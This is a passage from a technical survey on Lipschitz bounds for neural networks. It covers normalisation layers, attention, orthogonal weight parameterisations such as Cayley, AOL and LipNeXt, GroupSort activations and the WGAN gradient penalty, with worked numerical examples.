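Batch normalisation adjusts each channel to a standard spread. During training it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a trained scale γ and adds a trained offset. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the layer uses a stored mean and variance instead, so it multiplies each channel by the fixed number

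γ / √(σ² + ε),

where σ² is the stored variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Nothing in ordinary training limits this multiplier. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets multiplied by about 95.

Normalising the weights of the preceding layer doesn't solve the problem. Halving those weights makes the layer's outputs vary half as much, but batch normalisation divides by their standard deviation, which has also halved, so the original variation returns (apart from the effect of ε). Sedghi and colleagues warn of this "complicated interaction", although capping the norms improved accuracy in their experiments both with and without batch normalisation. Once a network is trained, an engineer can merge batch normalisation's multipliers into the preceding convolution and compute the norm of the combined layer. This gives a valid global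 bound, but the bound may be large because training didn't constrain it.

Layer normalisation takes the mean and variance over the entries of a single input instead of over a batch:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Because σ² now depends on x, the multiplier changes from input to input. For the input (t, −t), with γ = 1 and β = 0, the mean is 0 and the variance is t², so the first output is t/√(t² + ε). If ε were 0, this output would jump from −1 to 1 as t passed through zero, and the layer would have no finite Lipschitz constant. With ε = 0.00001, the output is continuous, but its slope at t = 0 is 1/√ε ≈ 316.

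In Euclidean length, the slope of layer normalisation at x is at most the largest |γ| divided by √(σ² + ε). With γ = 1, it is at most about 1 for an input with variance 1, but it can approach 316 for an input whose entries are nearly equal. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* derives a bound in the maximum norm, which is about 243,000 for an input with 768 entries, and describes it as loose. The Euclidean bound is smaller, but it still multiplies across blocks. If 24 residual branches each start with layer normalisation and otherwise have a constant of 1, each block has a bound of about 317, and together they have a bound of about 10^60. *LipsFormer* avoids this problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

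### Why attention has no global bound

Attention lets each element of a sequence use information from the others. The elements are vectors called tokens, which in a language model represent words or parts of words. For each token, a dot-product attention layer does three things:

1. It multiplies the token by one trained matrix to get a query, multiplies every token by another to get keys, and takes the dot product of the query with each key as a score.
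2. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to the score.
3. It averages the tokens with these weights and multiplies the result by a third trained matrix, V.

In dot-product self-attention, the averaging weights depend on the input. Suppose there are three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, and all the trained matrices are 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token moves to a small number t, its scores with the other two become ts and −ts, and its attention shifts towards one of them. The slope of its output at t = 0 is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. Because s can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

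*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, for any number of tokens and all the usual norms, provided the trained matrices aren't zero. When one token is zero, the layer's slope contains a term proportional to the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't make the layer Lipschitz.

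### Attention on a ball

If every token stays within a distance R of the origin, attention does have a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens in Euclidean length it is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A combines the query and key matrices. When R is large, doubling it roughly quadruples the bound, and quadrupling the number of tokens doubles it. If both matrices have norm 1, a sequence of 100 tokens has a bound of 39 for R = 1 and about 3,470 for R = 10. In the three-token example with s = 10, the formula gives 625, compared with the slope of 67 found above. For masked attention, in which each token uses only itself and earlier ones, 4n + 1 becomes n + 1.

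This bound holds only within a region of inputs defined partly by sequence length. Using earlier work, Castin and colleagues also state a second bound, which holds for any length but grows exponentially with R². With the same matrix norms, it is 30 for R = 1 and about 10^89 for R = 10. Dividing an attention layer by the first bound is feasible when the number of tokens is fixed, as in many image models. They warn that dividing by the second would dramatically reduce expressive power on shorter sequences.

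They also measured slopes on passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, using attention layers from the language models BERT and GPT-2. In most cases the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, so sixteen times as many tokens doubled it. On inputs they constructed to be steep, it grew as the square root, matching their bound. For two BERT models, these constructed tokens were about as large as real ones, so the worst-case growth does not require unusually large tokens. On real text, the trained GPT-2's slope sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer passages also had larger tokens.

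In an ordinary transformer, layer normalisation keeps the tokens inside a ball whose radius depends only on the normalisation's trained parameters and the number of entries in each token. So if ε is positive and the sequence length is fixed, layer normalisation followed by attention has a finite global Lipschitz bound, even though attention alone has none. The bound is attention's Lipschitz constant on the ball times the steepest slope of the normalisation, which may be in the hundreds.

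For RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalisation that divides each token by its length, Castin and colleagues suggest the simpler calculation of applying the attention bound with R = 1. This bounds how attention responds to changes in the normalised tokens. Bounding how the two steps together respond to changes in the original tokens would also require a bound on the slope of the division, which grows without limit as a token approaches zero.

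### Changing how attention computes its scores

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proposes replacing the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key. In the three-token example, the slope at t = 0 is then 1.42 for s = 1 and almost exactly 1 for s = 10. A token's distance to itself is zero, so its score with itself is always the highest. A distant token's weight shrinks much faster than its distance grows, so it can hardly affect the average.

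Attention based on the distance between queries and keys is guaranteed a finite Lipschitz constant only if the queries and keys use the same matrix. With different matrices, a token's query can be far from its own key and distant tokens can get similar weights, so the constant can be infinite. With a shared matrix, the layer has a global bound for each sequence length. In the Euclidean norm, this bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

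Performance dropped only slightly in tests that trained transformers to predict the next character of English text. With six layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.021 for dot-product attention and 1.023 for distance-based attention with a shared matrix. Also dividing each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound raised the loss to 1.103, but this version reached 1.029 with 16 layers. At a fixed learning rate, the dot-product version failed to train beyond ten layers, while both alternatives trained stably with 18.

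*LipsFormer* keeps the dot product but first divides the queries and keys by their lengths, so large tokens can't produce large scores. Like layer normalisation, this needs a small ε to prevent division by zero, and the bound contains the factor 1/√ε. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets ε to 0, which may make a finite bound impossible. Their own version sets it to 10^−6, so the factor is 1,000 in every attention layer.

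### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues kept a finite Lipschitz bound on whole transformers throughout training. Their design removes layer normalisation, averages the residual connections and divides the activation function by its steepest slope. It also divides the attention scores by d, the number of entries in a query, instead of the usual √d. After every training step, they cap the norm of each weight matrix and the size of each embedding, the vector that represents a word or part of a word at the input.

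The size of a token here is its root mean square, the square root of its average squared entry. The distance between two sequences is the largest size among the differences between corresponding tokens. Attention with d-scaling then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its queries, keys and values have size at most 1. For larger ones, the constant is at most the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger. Bounding the whole network's constant therefore takes two stages. The first starts from embeddings of size at most 1 and works out how large the tokens could become at each layer. The second uses those limits to bound each layer's constant and combines the results.

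The architecture enforces the declared region by capping the size of the model's embeddings at 1. The bound covers every sequence of embeddings of size at most 1, but it would not cover a larger vector fed directly into the first layer.

The small models, with 2 million parameters, did well. One with a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline, though the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. With 145 million parameters and ordinary internet text, the trade-off was much harsher:

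| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| *LipsFormer*, their version | none | 10^130 | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| Ordinary transformer | none | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

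The constrained model needed a Lipschitz bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text to match the ordinary model. With a bound that large, a margin of 10 between two scores would give a certified radius of around 10^−263, which is too small to be useful.

The bound grows quickly because the blocks' constants multiply. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a block without attention can together stretch their input by 16 × 16 / 1.1289 ≈ 227, where 1.1289 is the steepest slope of the activation function. Averaging with a weight of 1/24 reduces this to about 10.4 per block, but over twelve such blocks the bound still reaches about 10^12. Attention increases the bound far more, because its constant depends on the product of two sizes and the limits on those sizes also grow from layer to layer.

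The model's true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than the bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. These inputs came nowhere near the worst case, but they are only a sample.

The bound of 10 is also approximate. Newhouse and colleagues estimated the norms with two rounds of power iteration, and the weights exceeded their caps by around 10%. Averaging limits the effect. If each of the 24 branches had a constant of 1.21 instead of 1, their combined bound would rise by a factor of only 1.23. For text, though, even a bound of 10 is a weak limit on how much the output can change when one word is swapped for another. Two embeddings of size 1 can be a distance of 2 apart, so the bound allows the output to change by 20. The bound is more useful for small changes to the embeddings themselves.

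Researchers have since looked for attention layers with a bound of 1 by construction. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) designs its layers from gradient flows, and describes another 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz attention layer from gradient flows of convex functions. This works because a short enough gradient descent step on a smooth convex function never moves two points further apart. Such a step has the form x + g(x), so it is a residual block with a bound of 1 instead of 2. These layers have yet to match convolutional networks in certification. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with comparable certified radii, and considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

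## Building layers that make the bound tight

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how a valid product bound can exceed the true constant. It computes the absolute value of a number as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), the ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and the second layer adds the two entries. The resulting function, |x|, has slope 1 or −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2.

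Suppose x is positive and rises by 0.1. The pair changes by (0.1, −0.1), which has length 0.141. The ReLU blocks the second entry, leaving (0.1, 0), and the second layer turns this into 0.1. That layer would multiply a change's length by √2 only if both entries rose equally, but the ReLU never passes both entries at once. The product bound still includes the full factor of √2 for that layer.

Spectral normalisation divides both matrices by √2, which lowers the bound to 1. The network then computes |x|/2, whose Lipschitz constant is 1/2, so the bound is still twice the true constant. Adding hidden units to the same layer can't recover |x| while both matrices have norm at most 1. The network's slope changes at each unit's kink by the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, and the sizes of these products add up to at most 1, but |x| needs a change of 2 to go from a slope of −1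 to a slope of 1.

The loss multiplies with depth. Ten absolute values in sequence, with an offset before each, make a zigzag whose slope is always 1 or −1. Normalisation reduces the slope's magnitude to 1/1,024. If the zigzag were a classifier's score, the margins would shrink by the same factor while the bound stayed at 1, so the certified radii would shrink by that factor too.

### Sorting instead of switching off

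Sorting the pair avoids this loss. The first layer, divided by √2, gives (x, −x)/√2. Putting the larger entry first gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and multiplying by the row (1, −1)/√2 gives |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is also the function's true Lipschitz constant.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) turned this idea into GroupSort, an activation function that splits a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin. Near almost every input, sorting only reorders the entries, so it preserves the length of any small change and of the gradient passed back through the network. With a suitable implementation, MaxMin runs as fast as a ReLU.

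Anil and colleagues also proved that the ReLU's difficulty with |x| is general. Their theorem covers networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an activation that acts on each entry separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. If such a network's gradient has length 1 at almost every input, the network is linear. The gradient is a product of factors with norm at most 1, so its length can be 1 only if no factor shrinks it. In particular, the last layer's weights must keep their full length after multiplication by the slopes of the hidden units, so every unit with a non-zero outgoing weight must have slope 1 almost everywhere. This makes the hidden layer linear, and the same argument then applies to the layer before it.

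This rules out representing such functions exactly, but a deeper ReLU network might still come close. To test this, they trained networks to maximise the difference between their average outputs on two sets of points. They chose the sets so that the best 1-Lipschitz function, a cone of slope 1, achieves a difference of exactly 1. With 128 inputs and three layers, ReLU networks reached 0.51 and MaxMin networks 0.87. Seven layers raised these to 0.60 and 0.95. Networks that sort a whole layer at once reached 1.00 in every case, though they are often harder to train.

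A classifier doesn't need a slope of 1 everywhere, so the effect should be milder in classification. On handwritten digits with an enforced bound of 10, ReLU networks' steepest slopes on the training images were closer to 8, while GroupSort networks came nearer to 10. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were on for every training image. Those units acted linearly on these images, which suggests that training maintained the slope by making the network less flexible.

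### Which functions these networks can approximate

GroupSort networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Anil and colleagues' proof relies on two facts. First, for any two inputs and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between those inputs, some linear function with slope at most 1 takes those values there. Second, the maximum and minimum of two GroupSort networks are also GroupSort networks, because a larger network can run both side by side and sort their outputs.

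Minimums and maximums of networks can approximate a function f to within ε. For a fixed input x and each other input y, there is a network that agrees with f at both points. This network stays below f + ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole input set, so the minimum of the corresponding networks is below f + ε everywhere and still equals f at x. That minimum is also above f − ε near x. The maximum of finitely many such minimums, for different choices of x, is therefore within ε of f everywhere.

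Running networks side by side can increase the spectral norm. For example, stacking two copies of a row of length 1 gives a matrix of spectral norm √2. The theorem therefore limits the later layers in the maximum norm, which stacking does not increase, although distances between inputs can still be Euclidean. Anil and colleagues left open whether the result holds when every matrix has spectral norm at most 1, so their conclusion is a little too strong when it claims the result for GroupSort networks with orthonormal weights.

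ReLU networks can sort too, if they have shortcuts. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study residual blocks of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

which have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if τ lies between 0 and 2/‖W‖². Let W be the row (−1, 1)/√2, with τ = 2 and b = 0. For the input (1, 4), the ReLU is on and the block subtracts (−3, 3), which gives (4, 1). For (4, 1), the ReLU is off and nothing changes. The block thus returns the larger entry followed by the smaller one. This doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues' theorem about ReLUs, which covers only networks without shortcuts.

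Murari and colleagues proved two universality results for single-output ReLU networks of this kind. The first allows the layer that expands the input to the hidden width to have any norm, as long as the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. It therefore doesn't cover existing designs, which limit that layer's norm to 1. Murari and colleagues suggest leaving the layer unconstrained and penalising steep slopes at sampled inputs, but then the network is no longer guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz.

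Their second result puts explicit limits on every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. It uses the fact that any continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The network keeps a copy of the input in d entries of each layer, computes one linear function at a time, and uses the other three entries for comparisons and for the largest minimum so far.

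Neither theorem settles the question for classifiers, which have one score per class. Murari and colleagues extend the first theorem to several outputs, but their approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz. The theorems also don't establish how easily training finds a good approximation. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which proposes an alternative to MaxMin, observes that fitting the training data generally seems harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalising from it.

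### Keeping every singular value near 1

Sorting doesn't shrink changes, but the weight matrices still can. After spectral normalisation, the earlier example matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values 1 and 1/3. A change in the weaker direction shrinks to a third of its length in one layer, and could shrink by a factor of 59,049 over ten layers.

A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, which means it preserves lengths and angles. A network that combines such matrices with GroupSort preserves the length of every small change at almost every input. Its true Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, so the product bound is tight. Anil and colleagues proved that if a single-output network's weight matrices have norm at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can set all the matrices' singular values to 1 without changing the function.

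They tested both remedies by training networks to tell real digits from generated ones. The score was again the difference in average output. Every 1-Lipschitz network gives a lower bound on the best possible difference, so a higher score is better. ReLU networks with spectral normalisation scored 0.95. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the score to 1.36, making the weights nearly orthogonal instead raised it to 1.40, and doing both raised it to 2.16.

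### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues proposed in 2017, add a term to the training loss that pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The term is zero exactly when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After each ordinary training step, the method replaces W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, which changes each singular value s to s(1 + β − βs²).

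With β = 0.5, this update is one round of Björck orthonormalisation, an algorithm from 1971 that finds the nearest orthogonal matrix. Over five rounds, a singular value of 1/3 rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and then 0.999. In practice β is much smaller, and Anil and colleagues give 0.0003 as a common choice. The same singular value then needs about 5,900 updates to reach 0.9, even if the rest of the training loss has no effect on it.

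Brau and colleagues explain that the orthogonality penalty competes with the rest of the loss, so the weights may never become orthogonal and singular values can end up above 1. The penalty adds little computation to training and leaves the finished network as fast as an ordinary one, but it doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz bound.

### Computing the weights from free parameters

Reparameterisation trains an unconstrained matrix θ and computes the layer's weights from it with a formula that keeps their norm at or below 1. Training works as usual, except that each training step also has to run the formula and differentiate through it.

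Anil and colleagues used Björck orthonormalisation in this way, with two or three rounds per pass during training and 15 or more at the end. Stopping early leaves some singular values below 1 but none above it, because s(3 − s²)/2 is between 0 and 1 for every s from 0 to √3. So slightly underestimating the norm when first scaling the matrix does no harm. Three rounds took 0.059 seconds for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix.

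The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix without repeated rounds. It sets A = θ − θᵀ and computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If θ has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), then A has rows (0, −4) and (4, 0), and W has rows (−15, 8)/17 and (−8, −15)/17. Both rows of W have length 1, since 8² + 15² = 17², and they are at right angles. Every training pass requires a matrix inverse. Luo and colleagues point out that the transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. For example, it can't produce the matrix that swaps two entries.

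Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid the inverse. Their AOL layer takes each column of θ, adds up the absolute values of its dot products with all the columns, including itself, and divides the column by the square root of that sum. In symbols,

W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |θᵀθ|ᵢⱼ.

Since |xᵢxⱼ| ≤ (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2, the squared length of θx is at most the sum of Dᵢᵢxᵢ², so the norm of W is at most 1.

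For the example matrix, each column's sum is 25 + 20 = 45. AOL divides both columns by √45, so the singular values are 1 and 1/3, as they are with exact spectral normalisation. AOL does better when the columns are orthogonal. If their lengths are 3 and 5, AOL makes both lengths 1, while spectral normalisation makes them 0.6 and 1. The formula guarantees the bound but not orthogonality, although Prach and Lampert found that trained weights were close to orthogonal.

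The SLL layer, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), puts the same matrix D into a residual block:

x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

If x is a single number, θ = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, so one block with a bound of 1 gives the absolute value at full slope, apart from the sign. An earlier design, the convex potential layer (CPL), divides by the squared spectral norm of θ instead of using D, and is sensitive to errors in that norm. If power iteration underestimates the norm by 5%, the coefficient 2 in the example becomes 2.22, and the slope reaches −1.22. The same error in spectral normalisation would raise a layer's norm only to 1.05.

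Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build orthogonal matrices from a tall, narrow matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

A block reflector layer uses the weight matrix W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which reverses every direction in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. For V = (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The matrix to invert, VᵀV, has only as many rows as V has columns, which saves time and memory. A single layer can swap two entries of its input, which the Cayley transform can't do, but it can't rotate by 90 degrees, which the Cayley transform can. Two reflections in a row can produce a rotation. Lai and colleagues found deep networks of these layers competitive with other orthogonal designs.

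These formulas apply most directly to dense layers. For convolutions, the Cayley and block-reflector methods use them on the matrix at each frequency. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, during both training and inference. AOL has a version that works directly on the kernel.

Two other orthogonal convolutions rely on approximations. SOC approximates the matrix exponential with the first few terms of an infinite series, and Lai and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. LOT approximates a matrix square root with Newton's method. In Lai and colleagues' tests, it lost orthogonality for some weights even in 64-bit arithmetic, for instance when training started from a standard random initialisation.

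### Staying on the set of orthogonal matrices

A third approach trains the orthogonal matrix X itself and changes the optimiser so that X stays orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used it to train 1-Lipschitz image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. In its basic form, with learning rate η, each update has three steps:

1. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to X.
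2. Compute S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that transposing it reverses its sign.
3. Replace X with X · exp(−ηS/2), where exp is the matrix exponential.

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is a rotation. For example, the exponential of the matrix with rows (0, −a) and (a, 0) is a rotation by the angle a. An update that multiplies an orthogonal matrix by such a rotation keeps it orthogonal. Hu and colleagues combine this update with the momentum and scaling of the optimiser Adam. Their pseudocode leaves out the step that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, but their equations include it.

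Computing the exponential exactly would be slow. Since updates are small, Hu and colleagues approximate it with the first terms of its series, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, where A is the exponent. They stop at the A² term if the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, at the A³ term if it is below 0.25, and at the A⁴ term if it is below 1. For larger updates they compute the full exponential.

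With a = 0.03, stopping at A² stretches the matrix by a factor of about 1.0000001 per update, or about 1.001 after 10,000 updates. Stopping at A, which amounts to plain gradient descent, would stretch it by a factor of about 90 over the same 10,000 updates.

The remaining errors accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimiser computes X's singular values and resets them to 1. Brau and colleagues describe layers trained on the orthogonal set as exactly 1-Lipschitz at every step, but this is only approximately true for LipNeXt between corrections. Hu and colleagues found that skipping the correction lowered certified robust accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points.

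This update works on square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Each block rotates the channels at every pixel with an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some channels by one pixel, and rotates back with Rᵀ. It shifts a sixteenth of the channels in each of the four directions and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only reorders them and preserves length. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix, followed by an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

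Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a circular convolution on one channel preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. They state the theorem without a condition on kernel size, but it is false without one. On a 2-by-2 image, for example, the kernel with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2) also preserves length. The theorem holds for kernels at most half as wide as the image. If such a kernel has several non-zero weights, there are two single-pixel images whose outputs overlap at just one pixel. The outputs are then not at right angles, although the images are, so the convolution can't preserve length.

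### What each method guarantees and costs

In exact arithmetic, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Largest singular value | All equal to 1? | Extra work in training | Extra work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty | Can exceed 1 | Approximately | A few matrix products per update | None |
| Björck | At most 1 after rough scaling | Approximately | Several matrix products per pass | None |
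| Cayley | 1 | Yes | A full-size inverse per pass | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| AOL | At most 1 | Not guaranteed | Dot products of all columns | None |
| Block reflector | 1 | Yes | A smaller inverse per pass | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
| SOC | Can exceed 1 | Approximately | Several convolutions per layer | Several convolutions per layer |
| LOT | Can exceed 1 | Approximately | Many Newton steps, much memory | Fourier transforms for convolutions |
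| LipNeXt | 1 after each correction | After each correction | Up to five matrix products per update, and a full decomposition per epoch | None |

SLL isn't in the table because its layers are not linear. It guarantees a bound of 1 and takes about as much extra work as AOL. For most dense layers, "none" in the last column applies only if the final weights are computed once and stored. SOC can't do this because it applies its series to each new input.

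Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, evaluated the designs available at the time on memory, speed and certified robustness. Murari and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that residual layers such as CPL make better use of computing resources than other designs. The comparison predates block reflectors and LipNeXt. Lai and colleagues report that block reflectors need much less training time and memory than LOT, and run faster than SOC after training.

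Hu and colleagues' timings suggest that LipNeXt is the better choice for large models. On eight H100 processors, one epoch on ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a block-reflector network with 86 million. LipNeXt trains stably in 16-bit arithmetic, though with more rounding error, while the Fourier transforms in the block-reflector network need complex numbers at higher precision. This advantage hardly matters for a small network of dense layers, where the Cayley transform or a block reflector keeps the weights orthogonal throughout training without periodic corrections.

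## Penalising gradients at sampled inputs

A gradient penalty acts on the slope of the whole network at chosen inputs, rather than on individual layers. The method became popular through the Wasserstein GAN, a kind of generative adversarial network whose discriminator has to be 1-Lipschitz.

### Why a Wasserstein GAN needs a 1-Lipschitz critic

A Wasserstein GAN's discriminator, called the critic, gives each image a score instead of classifying it as real or generated. The difference between the average scores of real and generated images estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two distributions. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability mass moved times the distance it travels. If all the generated samples lie at 0 on a line and all the real ones at 3, the distance is 3.

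Finding the cheapest way to move everything is impractical for images. A theorem called Kantorovich duality gives the same number as a maximum over functions f with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

W = max ( average of f over real samples − average of f over generated samples ).

In the example, f(x) = x reaches the maximum of 3. Without the slope limit, f(x) = 100x would give 300, and there would be no maximum. With a limit of K instead of 1, the maximum would be K times the distance.

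The limit also makes the critic's gradient useful to the generator. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) proved that, if the best critic is differentiable, its gradient has length 1 and points towards the real sample along the straight line between any generated and real points matched by the optimal transport plan. *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an unrestricted discriminator's best value at a point depends only on how common real and generated samples are at that point. Its gradient at an isolated generated sample therefore contains no information about where the real samples are.

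### What went wrong with weight clipping

In *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping its weights. After every update, they set any weight above a threshold c to c and any weight below −c to −c (Luo and colleagues give 0.01 as an example of c). They called this a "clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

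Clipping gives a global bound on the critic's slope. A 512-by-512 matrix with no entry larger than 0.01 in size has a spectral norm of at most 5.12. The norm reaches 5.12 only if every entry has size 0.01 and the signs follow a very regular pattern. If the signs are random, the norm is about 0.45. The critic can therefore reach the maximum slope only with very regular weights, which remove most of its flexibility.

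Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017) proved in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* that a clipped ReLU network reaches the largest slope possible for its architecture only if every weight after the first layer equals the clipping limit c and each input has the same weight, c or −c, to all the first-layer units. All those units then compute the same signed sum of the inputs, apart from their offsets, and the output depends on nothing else about the image. The best critic always uses the full slope allowed, since otherwise scaling it up would give a larger difference, so a clipped network can almost never represent it.

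Gulrajani and colleagues saw similar effects in training. The clipped weights piled up at the two ends of the allowed range, and the critics learned very simple functions. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each clipping threshold they tried (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001). A factor of 2 per layer compounds to 4,096 over 12 layers, so the factor must stay close to 1 to avoid both exploding and vanishing gradients.

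### How WGAN-GP works

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, and their method became known as WGAN-GP. For each real image x in a batch, one critic update does the following:

1. It generates an image y and draws a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. It mixes the two images into z = tx + (1 − t)y, a random point on the line between them.
3. It computes the gradient of the critic's score D with respect to z.
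4. It adds a penalty for the gradient's length to the critic's usual loss, which gives

 D(y) − D(x) + λ(‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)².

5. It differentiates the average of this loss over the batch with respect to the weights, and updates them.

The default weight λ is 10, so a gradient of length 1.5 or 0.5 at z gives a penalty of 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. Training updates the critic five times for each generator update.

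The fifth step differentiates a second time, because the loss already contains a gradient. Suppose the critic is two multiplications, D(z) = abz. Its slope is ab, so the penalty is 10(ab − 1)² and its derivative with respect to a is 20b(ab − 1). The penalty depends only on the product ab, so it is zero when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Spectral normalisation would set both factors to 1.

The second differentiation makes training slower. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba timed a similar penalty on an image classifier. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 0.75 seconds without it. In Gulrajani and colleagues' tests, WGAN-GP took longer to converge than DCGAN, a standard GAN of the time, but its scores were more stable after converging.

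Batch normalisation doesn't suit the gradient penalty, because it makes the critic's score for one image depend on the rest of the batch, while the penalty applies to each image's gradient separately. Gulrajani and colleagues left it out of the critic and recommended layer normalisation instead.

They sampled on lines partly because of the theorem about the best critic and partly for convenience. They wrote that enforcing the constraint everywhere is "intractable" and that "enforcing it only along these straight lines seems sufficient".

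The gradient penalty worked well in practice. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" reports training 200 randomly drawn GAN architectures, each with both the standard GAN loss and WGAN-GP. On small ImageNet pictures, 147 architectures reached an inception score of 5 only with WGAN-GP, 42 did so with both methods, and none did so only with the standard loss. The range of architecture settings was chosen to show where WGAN-GP succeeds, but the difference is still very large.

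It's unclear whether gradient penalties help because they give a good estimate of the Wasserstein distance. *A Systematic Survey of Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2020) concludes that they improve results but that the distance does not explain why. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the rest of the loss also matters. Its experiment kept the architecture and gradient penalty of WGAN-GP but limited the critic's score to between 0 and 1. After 20 epochs on pictures of bedrooms, this reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality for which lower is better, from 102.5 to 28.4.

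### Penalising all deviations or only steep slopes

WGAN-GP's penalty is two-sided: it penalises slopes below 1 as well as above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues argued that this does little harm because the best critic has slope 1 almost everywhere on the data. The two-sided penalty did slightly better than a one-sided penalty in their early tests, though they did not investigate this fully.

Petzka and colleagues prefer the one-sided version,

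λ · max(0, ‖∇D(z)‖ − 1)²,

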